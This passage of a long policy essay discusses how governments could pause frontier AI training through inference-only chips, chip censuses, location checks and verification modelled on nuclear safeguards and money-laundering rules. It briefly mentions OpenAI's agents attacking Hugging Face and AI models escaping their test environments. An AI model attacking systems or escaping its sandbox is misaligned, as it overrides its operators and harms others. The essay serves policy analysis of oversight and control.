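| Extreme ultraviolet lithography | ASML | the only supplier | Netherlands |
| Mirrors for those machines | Zeiss | ASML's only supplier | Germany |

Lithography machines would be hard to smuggle, since shipping one takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes. Refined rare earths and high-purity quartz also come mostly from a few places. China refines most of the world's rare earths, so it has leverage over the chip supply chain even though it can't make the best chips.

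A single government could do a lot to stop production. The Dutch government, for example, could block all new machines, but TSMC could go on printing whatever it chose with the machines already in Taiwan. A switch to inference-only chips therefore needs inspectors at the factories who can compare the approved design with the chips produced. Taiwan and TSMC would have to consent to this. The US government's consent matters too, because most of the designers are American.

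Nvidia would lose its most important products. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has called AI doomsday scenarios totally unfounded, according to L.A. Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026). Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in August 2025 that the company's chips do not have kill switches or back doors and should not have them, arguing that hackers and hostile states would exploit any such feature. China's internet regulator had questioned Nvidia about suspected back doors days earlier.

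Reber's argument is a serious objection to Buterin's weekly signatures, which would let outsiders stop a chip. It applies less to an inference-only chip, which nobody can switch off remotely because the restriction is permanently built in. Nvidia's agreement would make the transition easier, but a law or an export rule could impose it without the company's consent.

### Old chips and Chinese chips

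Millions of chips capable of training AI would still be in use when the pause began. The working paper proposes that governments find and register the vast majority of them and verify that owners aren't using them for training. Fithian expects most chips to be easy to trace because they are expensive. A business that buys $10 million of computer equipment reports it to the tax authorities to claim a large deduction.

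This is convincing for an American cloud company but much less so for a smuggler. The chips smuggled into China may well outnumber those that trained GPT-6 Astra. The smuggled chips are less powerful and probably scattered among many owners, but a government could bring them together. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday acknowledge that countries might not keep up a pause unless the census is complete enough.

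The old chips would also have to last through the transition. A major upgrade to a chip factory takes about two years, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*. If factories stopped making the old chips before they could make the new ones in quantity, AI services would have to run on existing hardware. If factories kept making the old chips until then, companies would stockpile the last training-capable ones. In the meantime, governments could require companies to use all their compute to run inference for customers, a stopgap that AI Futures Project suggests for an emergency.

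The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimated China's own production at 1 to 4% of US production in 2025 and 1 to 2% in 2026. It didn't expect Huawei to make a chip as good as Nvidia's H200, which is no longer the best, before the end of 2027. Fithian adds that China can build the second-best type of lithography machine but still needs foreign components, and that the whole country has less AI hardware than OpenAI.

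That could change within ten years. If China's output were 1.5% of America's and doubled every year, it would reach the 2026 American level in about six years. The rest of the world would have stopped making training-capable chips, so even a modest Chinese supply would matter more each year. Holliday says the working paper covers only a plan in which both countries want to pause if each can confirm that the other is pausing. He thinks the United States could pause alone for a while to interest China, but not for ten years.

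### Training that is mostly inference

Much of today's training is reinforcement learning, in which the model uses inference to generate attempts at tasks. If those attempts took 90% of a training run's compute, a developer could generate them openly on inference-only chips. The rest of the run would need a tenth as many training-capable chips and would be easier to hide.

Letting chips run only approved models would close most of this gap. Reinforcement learning repeatedly changes a model's weights, and each round of attempts has to come from a recent version. A chip that accepted only approved weights would not run that version. Someone evading the rules could still use an approved model's answers to train a different model elsewhere, but copying an existing model's abilities is less worrying than creating new ones.

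Older chips have no such restriction. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* suggests other methods for them, such as wiping a data centre's memory every few minutes so that updated weights never finish loading, or repeating some computations to check that the chips did what their owner declared. The essay estimates that developers would need at least a year to find algorithms that work around these measures, unless AI sped up the research. That might be enough for an emergency, but governments would need measures that are harder to work around if the phase-out took several years.

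People can also get more out of a finished model by running it for longer. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives an example in which a capability that would normally take 10^26 training operations would need only 10^24, because the model makes repeated attempts and reasons for longer. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* replies that the gains shrink and then level off. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, campaigns for a halt to superintelligence.) The reply suggests that a pause on training would still slow progress considerably, though models would keep improving for a time.

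The pause does nothing about models that are already dangerous. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) points out that if such models exist, governments have to control inference too. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without training a new model. Ten years of producing inference chips would let people run far more such agents, unless regulators refused to approve their models.

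### Better algorithms on fewer chips

Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday say that a pause could last a decade or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient. If efficiency grows *e*-fold each year, a training run that takes 100,000 chips today would take 100,000/*e*^*t* of the same chips after *t* years.

| Yearly gain in training efficiency | Chips needed after 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
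|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 30,000 | 13,000 | 1,700 |
| 2-fold | 12,500 | 3,100 | 98 |
| 3-fold | 3,700 | 410 | 2 |

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance was halving about every eight months, close to the table's 3-fold row. At that rate, somebody could repeat Astra's training in an ordinary office well before the ten years were over. But algorithmic progress would probably slow during a pause, because researchers discover better algorithms by running experiments on the chips the pause would remove. The table also covers only a repeat of today's best training. The authors are mainly concerned with models well beyond Astra, which they think would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years.

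Some researchers would also restrict the search for better algorithms. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty, written for MIRI, under which the United States and China would ban such research and use interviews and whistleblowers to check compliance. The treaty would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations, fewer than DeepSeek used for its R1 model. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the hardware in a monitored facility.

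A ban on research is much more intrusive than a ban on a product, and harder to check. An approved model running on an inference-only chip could also look for better training methods. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes checking what capable models are working on, but notes that inference takes relatively few chips, so inspectors would have to cover nearly every chip.

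Ending production would still give both governments more time to react to cheating. *Agreements Have a Clock* assumes that compute keeps doubling every six months during a pause. A country that was six months behind when the pause began would at first need a year to catch up with a leader that had stopped, but less than six months if it began cheating two years in. A ban on new training-capable chips would remove much of that growth, so the catch-up time would shrink mainly because of better algorithms.

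### What it would cost

On cost, the authors argue that countries would keep the economic benefits of running AI. Analysts made a similar point in September, when Amodei's essay set off talk of a pause. Joel Brookhart of the research firm SemiAnalysis told the L.A. Times that a pause in developing new models would cause no "material slowdown" in growth, since customers could keep using current models. Mint's *Data-centre slowdown* adds that most businesses have been slow to adopt AI, so they could spend years learning to use existing models.

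Investors have more to lose. On the first trading day after the essay, Nvidia's shares fell 3%, AMD's 4% and Intel's 6%, although Amodei hadn't asked anyone to stop making chips. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate by The Information that Anthropic alone signed agreements for up to $517 billion of compute in the eleven months to August 2026. Many of those commitments run for years. Inference could absorb some of that capacity, but the companies have also borrowed and raised money on the promise of better models. Hospitals, universities and small firms that train their own specialised models would depend on the scientific preserves or any small-scale chips the rules still allowed.

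### Location checks, remote reports and adjustable limits

Governments could demand much less of a chip, such as a location check that shows only roughly where it is. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and sends back. Signals can't travel faster than light, so if the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sent the number, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server, and in practice within about 1,000, because light is slower in optical fibre. Delaying the reply can make the chip seem farther away, but nobody can make it seem closer without extracting the key.

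Such a check could reveal that a chip had moved from Malaysia to China, but not whether it was training a model. Detecting training would require the chip to report its activity, for example by sending signed records of how much computing it had done and how many other chips it had exchanged data with. Reinforcement learning would make those records harder to interpret too, because most of it looks like ordinary inference.

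Other researchers want limits that can be adjusted. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) simulated an Nvidia chip with a shared store of fast memory cut to an eighth of its size. The chip processed prompts up to 80% more slowly but generated text at nearly its normal speed. Training, like prompt processing, handles data in large batches, so a similar limit might slow it without much effect on chatbots, although the simulations covered only inference. Unlike an inference-only chip, this one could return to full speed when a pause ended. That also makes it easier to misuse, because whoever controls the setting can lift the limit in secret.

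Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* guesses that two of the milder measures, location checks and outside audits, would together add only about 1% to the cost of training. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, recommends that the US government speed up work on verification technology now, because the technology would be useful even if nobody ever needed to slow AI down. Location checks also need fewer people to agree, since the US government can require them as a condition of export.

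The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, took that approach. It would require export-controlled chips to have a way to verify their location within six months of the bill becoming law, and exporters would have to tell the government if they learned that chips had been diverted or tampered with. In December 2025 Nvidia said it was developing software that could estimate a chip's location from the delay in its communications. Customers would choose whether to install it, so a smuggler could leave it out.

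## What nuclear safeguards and arms control show

Knowing a chip's location helps an inspector only if she can check it against a complete list of chips. Inspectors have kept such lists for plutonium and enriched uranium for more than half a century, so people who want to control AI often look to nuclear history. According to a Foreign Affairs essay that the news site Minval Politika translated into Russian, Sam Altman often mentions the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) when asked how to regulate AI. The IAEA carries out the nuclear inspections. Amodei prefers the example of SALT, the 1972 missile limits.

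### The Baruch Plan of 1946

The earliest American plan would have taken dangerous nuclear work away from individual countries. In January 1946 the US government appointed a committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state. Ten weeks later the committee delivered the State Department's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946). The physicist Robert Oppenheimer was its main author, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The report divides nuclear activities into "safe" and "dangerous" ones. Mining uranium, enriching it and producing plutonium count as dangerous because each brings a country closer to a bomb. A new Atomic Development Authority would own the mines and plants and do this work. Countries could do the safe work, such as using radioactive isotopes in medicine.

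The committee chose ownership because it didn't trust inspection alone. An inspector visiting a national enrichment plant has to judge whether the owner wants fuel or bombs. If no country may own such a plant, finding a nationally owned one proves a violation. The ten-year pause on training-capable chips is based on the same reasoning, since an inspector who found a newly made chip wouldn't have to determine its purpose.

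Bernard Baruch, a financier and adviser to presidents, presented the plan to the United Nations on 14 June. In his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he told the delegates they faced "a choice between the quick and the dead". He had added punishments for violators, and no country could use its Security Council veto to escape them. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had, but only after the control system was working.

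Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. A telegram from the American embassy in Moscow, Smith (1946), quotes his call for an agreement to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks. The American plan would have opened Soviet territory to foreign inspectors while the United States still had the world's only bombs. Under Gromyko's proposal, the United States would have given up its bombs before anyone could check that the Soviet Union wasn't building its own. Ten members of the UN commission voted for the American plan in December, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council kept the plan from going further, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

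A better compromise on timing might not have saved the Baruch Plan. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* introduces documents from Stalin's personal files on the negotiations in late 1946. Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks carefully without necessarily believing that an agreement was possible or even desirable, according to Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*. The Soviet Union already had a bomb programme and could expect to catch up. An American offer to freeze AI development while the United States is ahead would put China in much the same position.

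### How inspectors account for plutonium

Governments later settled for a weaker system in which countries would own their nuclear plants and an international body would check their accounts of nuclear material. President Eisenhower proposed such a body in December 1953, and the IAEA began work in 1957. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, made IAEA inspections compulsory for most of the world. Five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons could keep them but promised to negotiate towards disarmament. All other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspection of their nuclear material. In return, they got access to civilian technology and some assurance that their neighbours were bound by the same promise.

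Almost every country joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, although it treats its members unequally. India refused partly for that reason, and Pakistan and Israel never signed either. An AI treaty that reserved frontier training for the United States and China would meet similar objections. Sinha points out in The New Indian Express that India ranks third in AI, and that every measure Amodei proposes for slowing China would slow other countries too.

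Safeguards, the IAEA's system of accounts and inspections, work much like a stocktaking in a shop. The operator of a plant records all the nuclear material that enters and leaves. Inspectors compare the records with what they can count, weigh and sample, and they use cameras and seals to watch the material between visits. The European Nuclear Society defines "material unaccounted for" as the difference between the real inventory and the stock in the account books. For any period,

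material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

Suppose a plant starts the year with 120 kg of plutonium, receives 310 kg and ships 295 kg. It should have 135 kg left, but inspectors measure 132 kg, so 3 kg is unaccounted for. They compare this with a "significant quantity", roughly the amount that could make a bomb, allowing for losses during manufacture. The IAEA sets this at 8 kg for plutonium.

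Three kilograms is less than a significant quantity and may not be missing at all, because plutonium sticks to pipes and every measurement is slightly wrong. If the combined error has a standard deviation of 1.5 kg, a plant that had diverted nothing would show a gap of 3 kg or more about once in 44 years. Inspectors would probably measure again. If they had measured only 126 kg the first time, the gap would be 9 kg. That is more than a significant quantity and six times the standard deviation, so measurement error could hardly explain it.

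The method works less well at large plants. If a plant processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year with an error of 1%, the standard deviation is 80 kg. If inspectors accept false alarms in 5% of years without a theft, the accounts give them a 95% chance of detecting a theft only when it exceeds about 260 kg, enough for over 30 bombs. The IAEA relies more on cameras, seals and frequent interim checks at such plants.

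### The same accounts for chips

Chips are easier to count than plutonium because they are separate objects that can carry serial numbers. Suppose a company starts the year with 400,000 chips, receives 150,000 and sells or scraps 60,000. If inspectors then count 478,000, 12,000 are missing, and no measurement error can explain the gap. IAEA inspectors already count whole fuel assemblies this way at ordinary power reactors.

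The number of missing chips that would matter is harder to determine. Fithian estimated that the GPT-6 Astra run used more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. At 100,000 chips for 150 days, that is 15 million chip-days. If the chips were Nvidia Blackwells, each does roughly the work of 2.5 H100s, so the run needed the equivalent of 250,000 H100s, or 37.5 million H100-days.

Epoch AI's middle estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents is about a third of China's compute, so China had about 2 million in total. If that is a tenth of the world's compute, the world had about 20 million at the end of 2025. Growth of 2.5-fold to 3-fold a year would bring the stock to roughly 50 million now. On that estimate, Astra's training used about 0.5% of today's stock for five months. All the world's chips could in principle have done the same computing in 18 hours.

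The significant quantity of chips, unlike that of plutonium, depends on how long a cheater is willing to wait, because someone with too few chips can run them for longer.

| Length of the training run | H100-equivalents needed | Share of the world's stock |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.25 million | 2.5% |
| 5 months | 250,000 | 0.5% |
| 1 year | about 100,000 | 0.2% |
| 2 years | about 50,000 | 0.1% |

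Companies rarely choose a two-year training run, because a competitor would have a better model before it finished. That reason would not apply during a pause. The 12,000 missing chips in the example would need almost three and a half years to do the work alone, but eight or nine such companies could do it in five months by combining their missing chips.

Inspectors would also need to account for how owners use the chips that are not missing. A site with 400,000 chips has 146 million chip-days a year. A frontier training run of 15 million chip-days would use about a tenth of them, so it could be hidden if owners could not account for 10% of the running time. To catch it as reliably as in the plutonium example, inspectors would have to measure forbidden use with a standard deviation of about 3% of total chip-days. That would be difficult while much of reinforcement learning looks like ordinary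 inference.

Present records are far from adequate. The gap between Epoch AI's lowest and highest estimates of smuggled chips in China is more than five times the hardware used in the five-month run.

The threshold for a "significant quantity" of chips would also need regular revision. The 8 kg figure has stayed the same for decades because the physics of a bomb doesn't change. If training efficiency triples each year while the world's stock of chips grows 2.5-fold, the share of the stock needed to repeat Astra's training falls by a factor of 7.5 a year, from 0.5% today to less than 0.01% in two years. Training a new frontier model at that point would take many more chips. Governments negotiating a treaty would therefore have to decide whether to prevent new frontier models or to stop more people from building models as capable as today's.

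### What inspectors missed in Iraq

A country's nuclear material accounts can be correct and still leave out most of a weapons programme. Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its nuclear centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, where they found the declared material in place. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors with much wider powers discovered that Iraq had been secretly trying to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings that earlier inspectors had not visited.

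The inspectors had mostly checked whether Iraq's declaration was correct, not whether it was complete. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that the IAEA now verifies both. The main reform was the Additional Protocol, which the agency's board approved in May 1997. Countries that accept it must also report on uranium mines, the manufacture of enrichment equipment and research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit more places, sometimes with only two hours' notice, and wipe surfaces for microscopic particles that reveal past enrichment.

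The protocol is voluntary. More than 140 countries have brought it into force. Iran applied it provisionally but stopped in 2021.

North Korea exposed a different weakness, in enforcement. In 1992 inspectors found from samples that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had admitted. When the IAEA asked to visit two further sites, North Korea refused. It left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The agency could only report the problem to the Security Council, whose members did not agree on measures strong enough to stop the programme.

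If AI inspections covered only registered data centres, they would repeat the mistake made in Iraq. To check that no site was missing from the register, inspectors would need records from the whole supply chain, including chip factories, makers of cooling equipment and power companies. They would have no equivalent of the particle samples taken at nuclear sites, because a training run leaves no lasting residue in the building. They would have to find a hidden site while it was running or get access to its records and staff afterwards.

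### The test ban left out what nobody could see

In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, without appointing any inspectors. Wind carried radioactive debris from atmospheric tests across borders, where aircraft could collect it, and distant instruments could detect the flashes and pressure waves.

The governments had wanted to ban underground tests too. Instruments could not always distinguish those from earthquakes, so a complete ban seemed to need inspections at the sites of suspicious tremors. Early that year Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington asked for seven, according to War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative*. The article argues that both figures were political judgements about how much uncertainty each government could accept, rather than figures from technical experts.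 Moscow also had to consider what inspectors might learn by spying.

A hypothetical example suggests that neither three nor seven visits would have given much certainty. Suppose 70 tremors a year looked suspicious and five of them were secret tests. Inspectors who chose sites at random would have a 20% chance of finding at least one test with three visits, and a 42% chance with seven. In practice they would have done better by choosing the most suspicious tremors, but with either number of visits, inspections would still have relied largely on a cheater's fear of being caught.

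The three governments dropped underground tests from the proposed ban and finished negotiating in less than two weeks. Fear helped them reach agreement, as parents worried about radioactive fallout in milk and the Cuban missile crisis had brought the superpowers close to war the previous October. The three governments also gave up little, since they could keep developing weapons through underground tests, which they did for almost three decades. France and China refused to sign and tested in the atmosphere for years afterward. The ban greatly reduced fallout but did not stop the arms race.

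An AI agreement of this kind could restrict activities that outsiders can see, such as building very large data centres or releasing models publicly. Governments could agree on it quickly, and it might do some good. Developers would then move their effort to whatever was still allowed and hard to observe, as the superpowers did when they moved their nuclear tests underground. Developers might, for example, get more out of existing data centres or use strong models only inside the company.

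### SALT and the speed limit

By 1972 satellites could photograph missile silos, which let the United States and the Soviet Union check each other's compliance with the agreements reached in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). A five-year interim agreement froze land-based launchers at about 1,050 American and 1,600 Soviet, and capped launchers on submarines. A separate treaty limited missile defences. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide its own launchers from them, so neither had to admit inspectors.

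The United States and the Soviet Union agreed because both expected a further race to be expensive and neither expected to win it. The Soviet Union had caught up in missiles by then. The United States could accept fewer launchers because it had more bombers and was ahead in putting several warheads on one missile.

The agreement's largest gap was that it didn't limit the number of warheads on each missile. Satellites could count silos but couldn't see inside missiles, so the negotiators limited only launchers. Both countries then added thousands of warheads without breaking the agreement. A limit on chips would have a similar gap, because developers can use better algorithms to get more from each chip, much as the two countries put more warheads on each missile.

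SALT is therefore a better precedent for a cap on compute than for Amodei's speed limit on self-improvement, and Sinha's objection to the comparison holds. The machine learning researcher Nathan Lambert goes further and argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier, although he still prefers pacing to a pause.

OpenAI has since suggested a measure that a speed limit could use. In November it published the record of its base models' perplexity, which measures how well they predict text they haven't seen. Mowshowitz, in *AI #196*, reports that the company asked other developers to do the same and proposed using the figure to pace progress. METR calculated from the data that the underlying prediction error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025.

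But only somebody inside the company can measure a model's perplexity. Two developers' figures would be comparable only if both used the same text, and a developer that knew the text in advance could train on it. Perplexity also misses improvements from reinforcement learning, because it describes base models. The waiting period that Amodei proposed in November is easier to check, because an auditor needs only the dates on which a company finished a model and first used it for research. The auditor would still have to work inside the company, whereas SALT did not require on-site inspectors.

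SALT's diplomatic lesson may apply to AI better than its method of counting weapons. In a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, freelance policy adviser Lorenzo Falcucci argues that describing China as a grave danger makes cooperation harder. He recommends starting from dangers that both sides recognise, as the SALT talks did.

### Where the comparison holds

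Andrea Miotti, founder of the non-profit ControlAI, which wants to prohibit superintelligence, argues in the magazine Persuasion that advanced AI is comparable to nuclear weapons. Both need a large, traceable industrial process with few suppliers. AI data centres use as much power as small cities, and the Federation of American Scientists used freely available satellite images to follow the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates. Miotti also warns that better algorithms and smaller, more efficient hardware could make monitoring impossible within a few years.

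He points out that people once doubted whether nuclear non-proliferation was possible, yet nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Fear of retaliation and luck also played a part, and nine countries now have the bomb, so this record is limited evidence that treaties work. The Foreign Affairs essay argues that people who use the nuclear analogy credit the control system with successes that are still disputed and may not last.

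The most important difference between nuclear material and AI models is that models can be copied. A theft of 8 kg of plutonium leaves the accounts 8 kg short, but copying a model leaves the original in place, so nothing is missing. Digi24's *Norocul se poate epuiza*, a Romanian summary of the essay, lists copying, transfer and adaptation among the reasons models are harder to track than nuclear material. Accounting can therefore cover the chips used to make a model, but the finished model needs other protection, such as strong security at the company that holds it.

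Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments built the first bombs and still control them. This may be less of an obstacle to inspection than the essay suggests. Private companies run many nuclear power plants, and the IAEA inspects those too, because the government that signed the agreement can order them to admit inspectors. But AI companies change their methods much faster than power companies do. An inspector who learns to recognise a normal training run might find that normal runs look different a year later.

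Civilian and dangerous uses are harder to tell apart for AI than for uranium. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to about 5%, while weapons typically use about 90%, and inspectors can measure the difference. The same AI model may help one customer find a drug and another attack a hospital's computers. Governments accepted nuclear inspection partly because it let them keep civilian reactors. An AI treaty would have to protect civilian uses too, probably by exempting inference and small models.

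The fear behind the test ban is also weaker for AI so far. According to the essay, AI has had no equivalent of Hiroshima, and the recent escapes of AI models from their test environments did no large-scale damage and mean little to most people.

### Research on checking an AI treaty

Researchers have begun to adapt nuclear verification to AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* sets three goals: finding AI chips, confirming that known chips are not being used for a large training run, and confirming that safety test results are genuine. It uses limits on training compute as a stand-in for limits on danger, because researchers don't yet understand AI safety well enough to write a treaty about danger itself. SALT's negotiators counted launchers for a similar reason.

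*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six largely independent ways to check the use of thousands of chips. One relies on security features in the chips and two on separate monitoring devices attached to them. The other three rely on people, for example through programmes that protect whistleblowers. Many of the devices either don't exist yet or haven't faced serious attempts to defeat them.

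Several imperfect checks can work well together. If each has a 50% chance of catching a violation and they are independent, three checks have an 87.5% chance of catching it and six have about a 98% chance. In the payoff table for the United States and China, the required chance of detection was 84% when the prize for winning alone was very large, and three such checks would meet that requirement. The chance of detection would be much lower if one secret base could escape every check. Most of the technical checks apply only to chips that inspectors know about, so Iraq's method would defeat all of those checks.

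The hardest technical problem is checking a data centre without learning its secrets. Zero-knowledge proofs look ideal for this, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that earlier systems still reveal the model's architecture (how its parts fit together), which many developers guard closely.

Arms control once solved a similar problem by limiting inspectors' physical access. Under a 1987 treaty that banned a class of missiles, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk. They could measure and scan large containers leaving the factory but could not walk around inside it. The equivalent at a data centre might be a device that records how much data passes between groups of chips without reading it. Training needs much more of this traffic than inference does, although developers are looking for ways to reduce it.

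According to a War on the Rocks article, better technology is unlikely to settle the matter. Its example is a treaty under which the United States and China declare every training run above a certain size and let each other monitor it. Each further check would reveal more about how the run worked. Hiding those details would leave more uncertainty, which domestic opponents of the treaty could use to demand still more checks. AI would help inspectors find violations in the records, but also extract secrets. The article therefore suggests starting with a warning system that reduces surprise but imposes no limits. Even that would not attract a country that expected a small lead in AI to become permanent.

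Some of this uncertainty is tolerable. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) warns against planning for the worst case. The American negotiator Paul Nitze thought verification was effective if it could reveal a militarily important violation early enough to respond. For AI, that would mean catching a five-month training run in its first two or three months, and ignoring a laboratory that trained a small model without permission. Panda also stresses that definitions are both tedious and critical. Work on them continues even after a system is running, and the IAEA (2022) was still adding and removing terms in its safeguards glossary after 20 more years of experience.

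### How long the nuclear agreements took

| Agreement | Start | Result | Time | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | committee appointed, January 1946 | blocked by the end of the year | – | an international owner, never created |
| IAEA | Eisenhower's speech, December 1953 | agency founded, July 1957 | 3.6 years | inspectors, at first with narrow powers |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | UN resolution, December 1961 | in force, March 1970 | 8 years | IAEA accounts and inspections |
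| Test ban | formal talks, October 1958 | in force, October 1963 | 5 years | debris, flashes and pressure waves |
| SALT | first talks, November 1969 | in force, October 1972 | 3 years | satellites |
| Additional Protocol | discoveries in Iraq, 1991 | approved, May 1997 | 6 years | wider access and particle samples |

Negotiators moved fastest where countries could already check compliance. American aircraft had collected debris from the first Soviet test in 1949, and spy satellites had photographed Soviet missile sites for years before SALT. The United States and the Soviet Union had both paid for such tools for their own reasons. Safeguards took much longer because the IAEA had to train inspectors, develop instruments and persuade governments to admit the inspectors. More than 43 years passed between Eisenhower's speech and the Additional Protocol.

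Negotiators of an AI agreement would start with satellites, sales records and tax filings that could help find large data centres, but they would have almost no proven way to check what the chips inside are doing. If the world's computing power keeps growing at the present rate, inspectors would have more than 200 times as much of it to track after a six-year delay like the one after Iraq.

Panda therefore wants the technical work to begin now, even if a political opening seems unlikely, and proposes an exchange between verification experts. In 1986, during the Cold War, a private American environmental group and the Soviet Academy of Sciences set up earthquake sensors near the main Soviet nuclear test site in Kazakhstan, although their governments had not agreed to ban underground tests. American and Chinese researchers could similarly try out their methods on one data centre. The Lowy Institute's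 *AI needs trust* argues that a third country, Australia, could help with verification.

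## A standards body modelled on the rules against money laundering

Governments needed years to negotiate most of the nuclear agreements, partly because they had to decide whom to let into their factories. In *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, the Greek translation of a *Foreign Affairs* essay, Trager (2026) proposes an AI body that would send no inspectors into companies and that governments could set up within months. Trager, who co-directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, models the body on the organisations that set standards for banks, airlines and ships.

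Governments would found the body with a declaration at a summit or a meeting of ministers. Its members would agree on safety standards and write them into their own laws. The body would certify countries that meet the standards, name those that don't, and ask members to trade AI technology only with countries that qualify. The standards could include:

- a ban on models that pose serious biological risks or threaten critical infrastructure
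- a duty on companies to accept monitoring and safety evaluations by third parties
- a requirement that recursive self-improvement happen only under strict oversight, and that people be able to stop it

Most of this amounts to shared standards, the weakest level of control. The requirement on self-improvement comes closest to a speed limit, but a country could meet it by having the means to slow or stop self-improvement without ever using them.

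Anyone could check whether a country had adopted the standards, because laws and executive orders are public. To learn what companies do, the body would rely on data from the firms that supply them with computing power and on information that leading developers agree to share.

The idea is older than the essay, which *Foreign Affairs* published on 3 December 2026. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) pointed to the Financial Action Task Force, which sets the world's rules against money laundering, and to the UN's aviation and shipping agencies. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes an earlier plan by Trager and others for an International AI Organisation. By 2024 the Carnegie Endowment thought the search for a single global body had faded, because the problems and the governments involved were too varied.

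In *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing*, a former chair of the Task Force's risk group also prefers finance to nuclear weapons as a model (Wagman, 2026). Banks, like AI developers, are private competitors whose failures can harm people in other countries.

### From a paragraph to a black list

A G7 summit in Paris set up the Task Force in July 1989 with a short paragraph in its declaration, so no parliament had to ratify a treaty. Membership has grown from 16 to 40 and includes every major financial centre, and about 200 countries and territories have promised to apply the standards, according to Trager.

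Within nine months the Task Force had written 40 recommendations, including that governments make money laundering a crime and require banks to identify their customers and report suspicious payments. The recommendations have legal force only where a government writes them into law. The Task Force can add to them quickly. It adopted new ones on terrorist financing within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001.

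Officials from other countries then evaluate each country. They read its laws and visit to question supervisors, police and banks. They grade its compliance with each recommendation and, separately, how well its system achieves results such as confiscating criminals' money. The members discuss the report before the Task Force publishes it.

A country with bad results usually has a year to improve. If it doesn't, the Task Force can put it on the "grey list" and monitor its progress on an agreed plan. The "black list" is for the most serious cases, such as Iran and North Korea. Members have to examine transactions with those countries much more closely and may have to restrict them.

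Banks often go further than the Task Force asks and stop doing business with a listed country. Suppose a bank earns $2 million a year from customers there and has a 1-in-500 chance each year of missing something that leads to a $1 billion fine. The expected fine is $2 million a year, which cancels the earnings before the bank has paid for any extra checks. The bank could also lose the relationships with other banks that it needs to make payments in dollars. FACT Coalition's *What to Know About the U.S. FATF Evaluation, and Why It Matters* calls banks unofficial market enforcers of the Task Force's findings.

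### What a listing does to a country

In a 2021 paper published by the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduces the capital flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of its GDP. An earlier Center for Global Development study of international payment records found a milder effect. Listed countries received up to 10% fewer payments, while the number they sent did not change. Neither estimate is exact, because it is hard to separate the effect of a listing from that of the problems that led to it.

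The political scientist Julia Morse found that countries listed by the Financial Action Task Force were more likely to bring their laws on terrorist financing into line with its standards. But the laws often achieve little. In 2022 the Task Force reported that 52% of the countries it had assessed had adequate laws for finding out who really owns a company, but only 9% were doing this effectively. WiredGov's *Beyond Integrity* (2026) argues that the Task Force's mandate should focus on reducing crime.

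This is a problem for an AI body that mainly reads laws. A government could require independent safety evaluations and then license evaluators who never find any problems. To detect this, reviewers would have to visit the country and question supervisors and companies, as the Task Force's reviewers do. Such visits would still be much less intrusive than placing inspectors in a laboratory.

The rules on money laundering have seriously harmed poorer countries. Banks make little money there and can't easily tell which customers are risky, so they leave. In 2013 Barclays decided to close the accounts of companies that sent money from Somalis in Britain to their relatives at home, although Somalia had few other links to the world's banks. The Task Force changed its procedures in 2024 to concentrate on richer countries and larger financial sectors, and it now normally gives the least developed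 countries two years to improve instead of one.

An AI body could repeat the mistake by listing a country that has no frontier developer and no money for an AI regulator. The country's hospitals and universities might then lose access to cloud services, with almost no gain in safety. Applying the standards only to countries with large data centres would avoid most of this harm.

### Banks and data centres

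| | Money laundering | AI, under Trager's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| How governments found the body | a paragraph in a G7 declaration | a declaration by leaders or ministers |
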